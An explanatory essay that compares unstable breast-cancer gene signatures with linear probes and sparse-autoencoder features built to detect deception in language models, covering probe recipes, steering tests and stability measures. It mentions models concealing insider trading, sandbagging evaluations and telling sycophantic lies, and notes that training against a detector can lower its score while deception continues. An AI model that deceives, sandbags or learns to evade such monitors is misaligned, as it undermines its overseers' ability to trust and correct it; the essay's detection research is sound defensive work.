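# Lessons from unstable gene-expression signatures for building deception and harm detectors

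## Gene signatures and activation detectors, and how they correspond

A gene-expression signature is a list of genes and a rule for combining their measured activity to predict an outcome, such as the return of a cancer. A deception or harm detector for a language model similarly takes numbers that the model computes while processing text and turns them into a score for whether the text is deceptive or harmful. In both cases, the builder has thousands of measurements on each example, but often only tens or hundreds of examples with a known answer. In the 2000s, cancer researchers found that under these conditions, different teams' lists of genes for predicting patient outcomes had almost nothing in common, although each list seemed to work.

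### From a tumour to seventy genes

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but a cell uses only some of them at a time. To use a gene, the cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived molecule that carries the instructions for a protein. The amount of mRNA from a gene is that gene's expression.

A microarray measures expression for thousands of genes at once. It is a small slide covered with spots, each holding strands of DNA that match one gene. The laboratory extracts RNA from a piece of tumour, tags it with a fluorescent dye and washes it over the slide, where the tagged strands stick to the spots that match them. A brighter spot means a more active gene. Software then corrects the brightness for background noise and normalises it so that slides can be compared. The result is one number per gene, averaged over all the cells in the sample. Zhu, McLachlan and colleagues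 (2008), in *On selection biases with prediction rules formed from gene expression data*, describe the usual problem of having thousands of expression levels for each tissue sample but few samples.

The best-known signature came from van 't Veer and colleagues, who studied breast cancer in 2002. According to *Refining gene signatures*, 70 to 80% of the patients who received chemotherapy would have survived without it, but doctors could not tell which ones. The team took tumours from 78 patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Within five years, 34 had developed distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body) and 44 had not.

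In *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis*, Sivaraksa and Lowe (2008) summarise how the team got from 24,481 genes to 70. A first filter kept about 5,000. According to Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, a gene passed if its expression changed at least twofold, with a P-value below 0.01, in five or more samples. The team then ranked the remaining genes by the absolute value of the correlation, across patients, between expression and outcome. They kept the top 70, the number at which their classifier did best. To classify a patient, the team correlated her 70 readings with the signature's reference profile. A correlation above 0.4 meant a good prognosis, and anything lower meant a poor one.

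The rule put 83% of the 78 patients in the right group, misplacing 5 who relapsed and 8 who did not. The team had chosen the genes using data from these same patients, so the figure overstates the signature's accuracy. The team also held back 19 patients as a test set, and a follow-up on 295 tumours supported the classifier, though 61 of those 295 patients came from the original 78. Ein-Dor and colleagues say the 78 were selected at random, while Zhu and colleagues say they were selected by clinical outcome. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the 44% relapse rate reflects the study's design more than the disease, much as many deception datasets are half deceptive because their builders chose that proportion.

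### Lists that did not match

Two other groups published gene lists for breast cancer at about the same time. Sorlie and colleagues (2001) clustered tumours by their overall gene expression, without using the patients' survival, and obtained five subtypes that differed in survival. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2003) found 128 genes that separate metastases from primary tumours. A refined subset of these genes also distinguished good from poor prognosis in various solid tumours.

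Ein-Dor and colleagues counted the genes that the lists had in common. Sorlie's list of 456 genes shared 17 with a longer van 't Veer list of 231, and 2 with Ramaswamy's list of 128. Both overlaps are small. Two lists of 456 and 231 genes drawn at random from the same 25,000 would share about 4 (456 × 231 ÷ 25,000). Random lists of 456 and 128 would share about 2, as Sorlie's and Ramaswamy's did. These estimates are rough because the studies did not all measure the same genes.

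The groups used different arrays, patients and analyses, and asked slightly different questions, which could explain why their gene lists disagree. Ein-Dor and colleagues removed these differences by using only the van 't Veer data and method, but the top 70 genes still changed with the choice of patients, because many genes carry similar signals that are measured with noise. In *Gene signatures for cancer research*, a retrospective from October 2024, Liu, He and Chicco still find few genes in common across signatures, and sometimes outright contradictions. They also note that several signatures, such as Oncotype and Prosigna, are available to clinics, so disagreement between lists has evidently not made every list useless.

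### Reading a language model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a row of numbers called activations, and each layer adds to that row. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

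A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, so that score = w · x + b, where x is the row of activations, w the row of weights and b the constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an example lies along it. There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the score, converted to a probability between 0 and 1, fits the training labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means method needs no fitting. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines the direction as the average activation of the examples that show the behaviour minus the average of those that do not.

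A detector has to give one score to a response with many tokens. In one variant, Bajwa and Poesio score every token and average the scores. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) average the activations first and score the result. If the score is linear, the two methods give the same answer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies a different set of features. It is a separate network trained to approximate each row of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary: x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction learned in training and all but a few of the strengths f are zero for any one token. Training balances accurate reconstruction against using few items. Each item is an SAE feature, and another language model often writes its verbal label based on the passages where the feature is strongest. *The Secret Agenda*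 (2025) tried SAEs with 65,000 features on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The features failed to detect deception on one task but showed some clear patterns in scenarios about insider trading. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) instead uses SAEs to break down a finished probe and separate the information it detects from what drives the model's behaviour.

Most of these papers evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 ranks honest examples above deceptive ones more often than not. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can have a high AUROC but no threshold that works in practice. The 83% figure for the 70-gene signature is instead the share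 of cases classified correctly at one fixed cutoff.

### The standard recipe for a deception probe

Later work often starts from a method in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Bajwa and Poesio rebuilt it with small differences in wording, as did Natarajan, Jain and colleagues in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

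1. Collect short true statements. Bajwa and Poesio used 306.
2. Place each statement in two transcripts as the assistant's reply. One transcript opens with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that calls for honesty, the other with one that calls for deception. In the version of Natarajan and colleagues the honest prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other swaps "an honest" for "a deceptive". The builder inserts the reply, so its words are identical in both transcripts.
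3. Drop the last five words or tokens of the statement. "The blue whale is the…" could still end truthfully or falsely, which keeps the probe from simply reading whether the claim is true.
4. Run the model and record the activations at one layer, on the remaining tokens of the reply only. The system prompt stays out, since it contains the label in plain words.
5. Rescale each activation to mean 0 and variance 1, then fit a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to predict which prompt the model had received.

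Only the instruction differs within a pair. Researchers hope that the difference in activations reflects an intention to deceive, and that the same direction will appear when a model deceives without being instructed to.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the original probe on layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. Natarajan and colleagues report that it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on material very different from the facts it was trained on, including cases where a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation). Bajwa and Poesio give the original figure as 0.964 on Roleplaying, a set of scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie.

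The rebuilt versions have done less well. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic-regression probe scored a perfect 1.000 on held-out facts but 0.706 on Roleplaying. They suspect the model's size is the cause. Natarajan and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, and ten test datasets. The standard probe's scores ranged from 0.984 on one dataset down to 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Probes trained directly on each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations held information that the direction learned from the facts missed.

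### The correspondences

None of the works named above fully compares gene signatures with activation detectors. The pairings in the table, and any lessons based on them, are inferences from two separate bodies of research.

| Gene signatures | Activation detectors | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Transcript | Well: each gives one row of measurements and one label |
| Gene | Activation dimension or SAE feature | Loosely: a gene is the same gene in every hospital, while a dimension or feature belongs to one model |
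| Tumour sample, averaged over cells | Response, averaged over tokens | Well |
| Cohort | Dataset of labelled transcripts | Fairly well, though a single template can produce a whole dataset |
| Relapse within five years | Deception label | Poorly: relapse is an observed event |
| Laboratory batch | Prompt format | Partly: the prompt may also define the label |
| 70 genes, reference profile and cutoff | Probe direction or chosen SAE features, with a threshold | Well for chosen features; an ordinary probe keeps every dimension |

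The second row limits what a detector builder can borrow from work on gene signatures. Two cancer teams can count the genes their lists share, but two teams working on different language models can't compare dimensions this way, because dimension 512 of one model has no counterpart in the other. Even within one model, a single dimension may mean little. Yoo and Skapars work with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, rather than treating single dimensions as natural units. Lists of SAE features are the closest equivalent to lists of genes, provided that both teams use the same SAE.

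Liu and colleagues list the handling of batch effects and differences between sequencing platforms among the reasons gene signatures disagree. Prompt format looks like the equivalent of batch for probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes while varying four ingredients, and the wording of the system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. They take this as a sign that different prompts pick out different kinds of deceptive intent. If so, the correspondence is only partial, because the prompt carries some signal while a laboratory batch is pure nuisance.

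In the standard recipe, all deceptive examples share one prompt and all honest examples share another, so the prompt completely predicts the label. A cancer team would have the same problem if it sent all the relapsing tumours to one laboratory and the rest to a second, because nothing in the data could then separate the effect of the disease from that of the laboratory. Leaving out the prompt's own tokens helps only partly, because the activations on the reply still depend on the prompt. It seems that only tests on data built differently can establish what such a probe has learned.

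### Where the comparison fails

Data are far easier to get for language models than for patients. Van 't Veer and colleagues had to follow a patient for five years to know that the patient had stayed well, while a detector builder can generate transcripts at will. Natarajan and colleagues, for instance, added eleven synthetic sets of about 200 facts each. The advantage is probably smaller than it looks, though. Changing the facts hardly affected their probes, which suggests that 300 facts under one pair of prompts provide much less information than 300 independent patients.

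Researchers routinely steer language models, which means adding a probe direction to the activations while the model runs to see what changes. The equivalent experiment with genes is possible in cultured cells and animals, but researchers cannot turn up a gene in a patient to see whether her cancer returns. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that one unit moves the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one, then asked the model whether a steered honest transcript was deceptive. At two units, the difference-of-means direction moved the model's answer by 1.53 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The logistic-regression direction, which detected deception better on new datasets, moved it by only 0.13 times that gap. Neither direction had much effect on how deceptive the model's subsequent writing was. A direction can therefore predict deception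 well without having much influence on what the model does, and a builder can check for this by steering.

The comparison is weakest on the outcome being predicted. The five-year limit in the breast cancer study is a convention, but doctors can detect a metastasis, whereas deception has no comparable physical event. The standard recipe takes its labels from the prompts. Yoo and Skapars used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to grade each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and dropped the ambiguous ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* counts a model as deceptive in its experiments if it was instructed to answer incorrectly. These definitions need not agree, and researchers dispute them. An AUROC of 0.96 therefore measures agreement with a particular labelling procedure, and the detector may reproduce that procedure's mistakes.

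Training a language model against a deception detector may lower the model's score while the deception continues. Gene signatures don't have this problem, because publishing a list of genes does not change the tumour.

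## Why many different feature lists predict equally well

### Seventy genes out of a thousand

A single breast cancer dataset can produce gene lists that disagree. Ein-Dor and colleagues showed this with 96 patients from the van 't Veer study and the 5,852 genes that passed their activity filter, using van 't Veer's method throughout.

They started by counting the genes with any link to outcome. For each gene, they correlated its expression with a row of 96 ones and zeros, where a one meant no metastasis within five years. They then shuffled the row 100,000 times. The gene's P-value is the fraction of shuffles that gave a correlation at least as strong as the original. Some of the 5,852 genes will get a small P-value by chance, so the team chose a cutoff with a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning that about one in ten of the genes that passed would be a false alarm. In total, 1,234 genes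 passed. If the estimate is right, roughly 1,100 genes carry some information about whether a breast cancer will spread, and a list of 70 can include about 6% of them.

The team next tested whether the top 70 genes predict better than genes further down the ranking. They ranked all the genes using 77 of van 't Veer's 78 training patients, cut the ranking into consecutive blocks of 70 and built a classifier from each block. Seven lower blocks did as well as the top one, and the lowest of them held the genes ranked 701 to 770. The test set had only 19 patients, so one extra mistake moves the error rate by five percentage points, and fairly large differences could go unnoticed. The team therefore repeated the comparison on 1,000 random splits of the 96 patients. In more than 70% of the splits, at least one lower block matched or beat the top block, and on average about four did. With so many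 lower blocks to compare, some may match the top block by luck, so these figures probably overstate somewhat how well the lower blocks predict.

Finally, the team varied the patients by drawing groups of 77 from the 96, keeping the proportion of relapses fixed. They listed the top 70 genes for each group. Any two groups share at least 58 patients, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. The team then used bootstrapping to imitate two separately collected cohorts. Bootstrapping draws patients with replacement, so one patient can appear several times and another not at all. The average overlap fell to 12.2 of the 70 genes. Two random lists of 70 from 5,852 genes would share less than one gene on average (70 × 70 ÷ 5,852 ≈ 0.8), so the ranking reflects some real signal, but it doesn't reliably identify which genes belong at the top.

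### Why the lists change and the predictions don't

Ein-Dor and colleagues attribute the instability to a combination of factors. Many genes are informative, their correlations with outcome differ only slightly, and measurements of those correlations are noisy. They estimated the noise by splitting the patients into separate groups of equal size and measuring how much each gene's correlation varied between groups. Extrapolating to 77 patients gave a standard deviation of about 0.1. A textbook approximation, (1 − r²)/√(n − 1), gives nearly the same figure for a correlation r of 0.4 and n = 77 patients. The genes that van 't Veer and colleagues selected had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

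Two genes might have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35. If each estimate has an independent error of 0.1, the difference between the estimates has an error of about 0.14, and the weaker gene will rank higher in roughly 36% of studies. Such swaps are rarer between related genes because their errors partly cancel. When hundreds of genes have correlations just below the highest, a few will reach the top of the list by chance. Ein-Dor and colleagues found that even genes ranked around 1,000th had a real chance of reaching the top 70 in another sample.

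All three conditions matter. If only 70 genes carried information, noise would reorder the list without much changing which genes were on it. Large gaps between the genes' correlations would also help keep the same genes on the list. More patients would reduce the noise, though the number needed depends on how close the correlations are to each other.

The different lists probably predict about equally well because most of the informative genes measure the same few things. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* identified 524 genes associated with survival under a strict correction for multiple tests. Of these, 71% correlated strongly with proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, and another 26% with the oestrogen receptor, a protein that lets some tumours respond to oestrogen. A score that combines 70 noisy readings of proliferation will be much the same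 whichever 70 it uses. The oestrogen receptor alone does not explain the similar accuracy, because Ein-Dor and colleagues' classifiers kept their accuracy in a version of the data where receptor status no longer correlated with outcome.

More data will not always single out one correct list. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) gives an example with three genes, A, B and C, and a disease outcome. A directly influences the outcome, while B only varies with A. A and B are not copies of each other, but they carry the same information about the outcome. The pairs {A, C} and {B, C} therefore predict equally well, even with infinitely many patients, and neither contains a redundant gene.

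They also simulated gene-expression data that closely imitated real measurements, with between 300 and 30,000 samples. The number of equally good signatures fell at first as the sample grew, but from 4,500 samples onwards it stayed between 160 and 644. Part of the disagreement between lists seems to come from small samples and go away with more data, while the rest seems to come from redundancy among the genes. How well this result predicts the disagreement that would remain in real tumours depends on how accurate the simulation was.

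### The same redundancy in a language model

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for this kind of redundancy in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their question was whether the model has one general direction for truth or a separate one for each kind of truth. They assembled five sets of true and false statements:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
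- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (a conclusion that follows from its premises)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (judgements about whether an action was wrong)

The ethical set had 4,000 examples. The other sets had about 1,200 each, which another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote and the researchers filtered by hand.

They added two sets about lying. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science questions, asked again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. In the other set, which they call expectation-inverted, they prompted the model to act as a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie. They also included tests from earlier work on insider trading, sandbagging and roleplaying. The probes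 were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33, averaged over the response tokens.

To find several directions in the same data, Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together and take its direction w.
2. Remove from every example the part that lies along w, by replacing x with x − (w·x / w·w) w. Every example now scores zero along w, so that direction can no longer separate true from false.
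3. Train a new probe on what is left. Its direction is at right angles to w.
4. Remove that direction too, and repeat.

The first five directions all classified well across every domain. Accuracy for the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. If the model stored truth along a single direction, the probe in step 3 would have done no better than chance. The experiment resembles Ein-Dor and colleagues' test of lower-ranked blocks of genes. In both, the examples stay the same, the best features are excluded, and the next ones still predict well.

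Although the five directions are perpendicular, the values along them can still rise and fall together from one example to the next, just as the expression levels of two different genes can. A builder who combined the five probes would therefore gain less than from five independent sources of evidence. The statements are also mostly machine-written, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they may contain subtle biases, which a probe could pick up instead of truth.

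The method also finds narrower directions. After removing the five general ones, the researchers removed directions shared by only some of the domains, then trained probes on one domain at a time. The directions these probes learned worked well on their own domain and were close to chance elsewhere. An ordinary probe trained on one domain probably mixes general and narrow directions, in proportions that depend on its training data.

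Comparing probes by their weights can therefore be as misleading as comparing gene lists by their members. A probe trained on definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, yet the cosine similarity between the probes' directions was near 0 for most pairs of domains (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so thousands of weights can differ with hardly any effect on the scores. A similarity measure that accounts for this variation shows that the probes agree.

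However, earlier probes and those trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on everything at once did well on these too, so a direction that covers them exists, but training on the narrower sets had not produced it. Probes that look interchangeable on familiar data may all fail on a kind of deception that none of them was trained on.

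### A predictor need not be a cause

If hundreds of lists predict equally well, a gene's place on one of them is weak evidence that it drives the disease. Ein-Dor and colleagues drew this conclusion for drug development, where researchers had hoped to find targets among the 70 genes. Several genes with known roles in cancer ranked too low in the original ranking to be among the 70. NRAS, which can turn a cell cancerous when mutated, ranked 260th, and IL-6, which helps tumour cells survive, ranked 502nd. Ein-Dor and colleagues advise anyone looking for targets to search the whole list of survival-related genes.

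Causes can also be poor predictors. *Systematic identification of mutations and copy number alterations associated with cancer patient prognosis* tested whether mutations in the genes known to drive cancer separate patients who do well from those who do badly, and found that they generally do not. The analysis then covered every commonly mutated gene. In breast cancer, 128 genes were mutated in at least 2% of patients, and none of these mutations was significantly associated with outcome.

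A trained probe can even put a large weight on an activation that is unrelated to the label. Suppose one activation, u, equals deception plus noise, and another, v, contains only the same noise. The best detector is u − v, which cancels the noise. It gives v a weight of −1, although v alone does not predict deception. Someone who used the weights to find where the model represents deception would wrongly include v.

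Defenders of the gene signatures argued that the lists were not arbitrary because different genes on them could reflect the same biological processes. Yu, Sieuwerts and colleagues (2007), in *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer*, drew 500 training sets from one group of patients, found the 100 most predictive genes in each and noted which processes recurred. Published signatures contained more genes from these processes than expected by chance. Several of these researchers had helped to build one of those signatures, a list of 76 genes from Rotterdam. Shen, Chinnaiyan and Ghosh (2008), in *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, compared four signatures and found that all were linked to oestrogen signalling and had other pathways in common.

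Drier and Domany (2011) tested the claim more strictly in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer…*. (Domany had also worked on the Ein-Dor study.) They used a public catalogue of gene functions to find which biological processes appeared in the 70-gene signature, and which in the Rotterdam signature, more often than expected by chance. The catalogue has thousands of overlapping entries, so some matches will occur by luck. After a standard correction for this, DNA replication was the only process found in both lists, and only at a false discovery rate of 31%.

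That correction may be too harsh because the entries overlap, so Drier and Domany also compared the uncorrected results with those from random gene lists. Without the correction, the two signatures had 18 processes in common, most of them related to cell division. Only 1.5% of 5,000 pairs of random lists had that many in common, so the signatures do share some biology. But when Drier and Domany removed the genes that closely tracked proliferation, just one or two common processes remained, and random lists matched that most of the time. Doctors knew that proliferation matters for prognosis long before anyone measured gene expression.

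They also found faults in the earlier work. Yu and colleagues had not corrected for the number of processes they tested, and had compared each signature with their own list of recurring processes instead of with the other signatures. Shen and colleagues had used an unusual P-value. One of their shared pathways had a single gene in the 70-gene list. A random list has a 3.5% chance of containing at least one gene from that pathway, but their formula gave the chance of containing more than one, about 0.05%, which made the match look far more significant.

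Drier and Domany concede that the full datasets probably reflect a few common pathways, even if the short lists fail to show them. *A comprehensive analysis of prognostic signatures* supports this. It enlarged nine signatures by adding every gene that correlated with one already on the list, and the enlarged versions shared 11 groups of functions. A later review, *How to Predict Metastasis in Luminal Breast Cancer?*, reports that the 70 genes correspond to six hallmarks of cancer, such as invasion and the growth of blood vessels. Categories this broad would fit many lists, so the match is weak evidence of common pathways unless random sets of 70 genes fit them less well.

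In *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer are lacking a sensible biological meaning*, Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues (2021) tested 48 signatures. For each one, they removed the signature's genes and all genes known to take part in the same biological processes, then drew random sets from the genes that remained. For every signature, some of these sets still separated patients with good and poor survival. Manjang and colleagues conclude that none of the 48 has a sensible biological interpretation, which seems too strong. A random set can separate patients significantly without predicting survival as accurately as the signature does, and genes outside the removed processes may still vary with genes inside them. The experiment shows that a plausible biological explanation of a signature's genes is no evidence for the signature, since sets with a quite different explanation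 can pass the same test.

The same caution applies to the verbal labels on SAE features. A feature labeled "lying" or "concealment" does not necessarily cause the model to deceive, even though a detector that uses such features looks more trustworthy than one that uses features about punctuation.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Researchers can test for causes directly in a language model by steering it. Ying and colleagues did so on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed the difference between their log probabilities, log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

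Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer over the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. Both effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence and seldom changed which answer it favoured. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model writes.

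The test favours the narrow directions, because its questions are about facts and so were many of the training sets. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would steer on questions from every domain. Still, the result resembles an idea about tumours. Ein-Dor and colleagues speculated that breast cancer might consist of several hidden subtypes, each with its own "master" genes controlling metastasis. Such a gene would correlate strongly with outcome within its subtype but could rank low in a mixed group of patients. If deception works similarly, ranking features over pooled examples would favour those that are moderately useful everywhere and could miss those that matter most for one type of deception.

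Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering for three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy. They tested the difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions, as well as an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows results on datasets unlike the training data. The steering columns show how far steering at two units shifts the model's judgement of a transcript, again as a multiple of the normal gap.

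| Direction | Deception: AUROC | Deception: steering | High stakes: AUROC | High stakes: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.35 | 0.737 | 1.34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.21 | 0.755 | 0.68 |

For both behaviours, the logistic-regression probe is the best for detection but the worst for steering. The gap in detection is modest, and for deception its confidence interval overlaps with that of the difference-of-means probe. The gap in steering is much larger. The example of u and v suggests a possible explanation. Logistic regression can use v to cancel noise, so steering along its direction also lowers v, which does not happen when the model really deceives. Because v has the same average in honest and deceptive examples, the difference-of-means direction leaves v out and captures the change that separates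 them.

The pattern did not hold for sycophancy, where the best detector was a difference-of-means probe that read only the last token (AUROC 0.879), but the attention probe's direction steered best. Bajwa and Poesio think their data may be responsible. The sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over all tokens diluted the signal in the other directions they steered with. They never tried steering with the last-token probe, so it might have steered well too. They also used difference-of-means directions to choose the layers for every test, which slightly favours that method throughout the comparison.

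Detection and steering results disagreed most on AI Liar, a set of 54 transcripts in which the same answer is honest or deceptive depending on the situation described in the prompt. The logistic-regression probe separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.974, but adding its direction to honest transcripts made the model slightly less likely to call them deceptive. The probe could still work as a monitor, which only has to rank transcripts correctly, but its accuracy is no evidence that the model uses the probe's direction to represent deception.

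## Deciding what must be stable and measuring it

A builder who trains a deception detector twice, on two samples of transcripts, can compare the selected features, probe directions, scores and verdicts. A verdict is the decision to flag a transcript or let it pass, and it depends on the threshold the builder sets. Two probes with the same direction rank transcripts in the same order, and two detectors with the same scores and threshold give the same verdicts. The reverse doesn't hold, since gene lists with little in common can still predict about equally well.

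### What each use depends on

The feature list has to be stable when somebody will act on the features themselves, as when a company looks for drug targets or a reviewer trusts a detector because of the labels on its SAE features.

The direction must be stable if engineers write it back into the model, for instance to steer it. A monitor that sends the 100 most suspicious transcripts each day to human reviewers needs only a stable ranking, so its builder can tolerate unstable features and weights. A filter that blocks responses automatically needs stable verdicts, as does a doctor deciding whether a patient should have chemotherapy.

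Equal accuracy guarantees none of these. Two detectors that each classify 80% of transcripts correctly may agree on every transcript, or may make no mistakes in common and disagree on 40%.

### Counting shared features

The simplest measure of list overlap divides the number of shared features by the length of the lists. In Ein-Dor and colleagues' bootstrap experiment this gives 12.2 ÷ 70, or 17%. Long lists overlap more than short ones by chance alone, however, so Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction. For two lists of k features from a total of N, with r features in common:

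index = (r − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

The term k²/N is the expected overlap between two random lists, because each of the k features on one list has a k/N chance of being on the other. The index is therefore the overlap beyond chance as a fraction of its maximum. Identical lists score 1, unrelated lists score about 0, and lists that overlap less than expected by chance score below 0.

For the bootstrap experiment, k²/N is 70² ÷ 5,852 ≈ 0.84, and the index is (12.2 − 0.84) ÷ (70 − 0.84) ≈ 0.16. When Ein-Dor and colleagues drew groups of 77 from the same 96 patients, the lists shared 33.7 genes, which gives an index of 0.48. The method and the data are the same in both cases, so a stability figure means little unless the builder also reports how much the samples overlapped.

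The correction hardly matters here because 70 is a tiny part of 5,852, but it matters a great deal for a detector that keeps 2,000 of a model's 4,096 activations. Two lists of that size would share about 977 activations by chance. If they shared 1,100, the plain overlap would be 55%, but the index would be only 0.12.

Some older measures fail in the opposite case, when lists are short. One that Kuncheva examined gives the share of features that two lists both include or both leave out. Two lists of 70 genes from 5,852 with no gene in common would score 0.98, because both leave out nearly every gene. In a test on ten random orderings of features, only the corrected index stayed near zero at every list length. For more than two lists, the builder averages the index over all pairs, so ten runs give 45 comparisons.

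The index ignores the order of features within a list, and Oka and Takefuji (2026), in *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, consider this a fundamental flaw. Their own test ranks the features, deletes the top one and ranks the rest again. A method passes only if the features ranked 2nd to 20th each move up exactly one place. On data from 705 breast cancer patients, all four supervised models failed. Two simpler methods passed, one ranking features by their variance and the other by their correlation with survival. But those two methods score each feature separately, so deleting one cannot affect the order of the rest. Van 't Veer's ranking would pass for the same reason, even though its lists were unstable. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a ranking would hold up on a new set of patients.

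A more serious weakness is that the index treats near-duplicates as different features. If one list contains a gene for cell division and the other a different gene that rises and falls with it, the index counts a complete mismatch. The software package stabm, documented on R-universe, includes measures that adjust for similarity between features. Reporting both kinds of measure is useful because a low plain index with a high adjusted one suggests that the lists contain different but equivalent features, while two low figures suggest that they capture different information.

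Lists can also change with the ranking statistic, even when the data stay the same. Boulesteix and Slawski (2009), in *Stability and aggregation of ranked gene lists*, ranked 12,265 genes by how strongly they differed between two types of leukaemia, using five established statistics on the same 128 samples. Only one gene appeared in all five top tens. They also describe imitating changes in the data by removing some examples, bootstrapping, adding noise or switching the labels of a few examples. They note that switching labels usually changes a ranking more than leaving the same examples out. It seems particularly useful for deception data, where graders disagree about what counts as a lie.

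### From directions to scores

The ordinary cosine similarity of two probe directions, w_A · w_B / (|w_A| |w_B|), ignores how much each activation varies. Ying and colleagues correct for this with a version called the Mahalanobis cosine:

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together.

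The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores. Probe A gives each transcript the score w_A · x + b_A. Across the test data, the variance of that score is w_Aᵀ Σ w_A, and its covariance with probe B's score is w_Aᵀ Σ w_B. The constants b_A and b_B don't affect these values because each shifts all of its probe's scores equally. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the covariance of the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is the definition of correlation. A builder doesn't need to compute Σ, which has 67 million entries for Llama-3.3-70B, because scoring the test transcripts with both probes and correlating the results gives the same number.

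An example with two activations shows how far the two cosines can differ. Suppose probe A has weights (1, 3), probe B has weights (1, −3), and the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1.

- Ordinary cosine: (1 × 1 − 3 × 3) ÷ (√10 × √10) = −8 ÷ 10 = −0.8
- Correlation of scores: (100 × 1 − 1 × 9) ÷ (100 + 9) = 91 ÷ 109 ≈ 0.83

The probes have nearly opposite weights, yet they rank transcripts similarly because almost all the variation is in the first activation. This agreement depends on the data. If both activations had a variance of 1, the correlation between the probes' scores would also be −0.8. The probes are also poor substitutes for each other in steering, since one raises the second activation and the other lowers it.

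Ying and colleagues tested how well the Mahalanobis cosine and the ordinary cosine predict transfer. They trained a probe on one dataset, measured its AUROC on another, and compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the second dataset. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs and did not distinguish good transfer from weak transfer, such as the AUROC of 0.60 when a probe trained on sycophantic lies was tested on definitional statements. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

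Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this close fit to future work. Part of the explanation is probably that a probe trained on the target data separates true from false almost perfectly on that data, so its score is nearly equivalent to the label. Any other probe whose scores correlate with it will then tend to classify well too.

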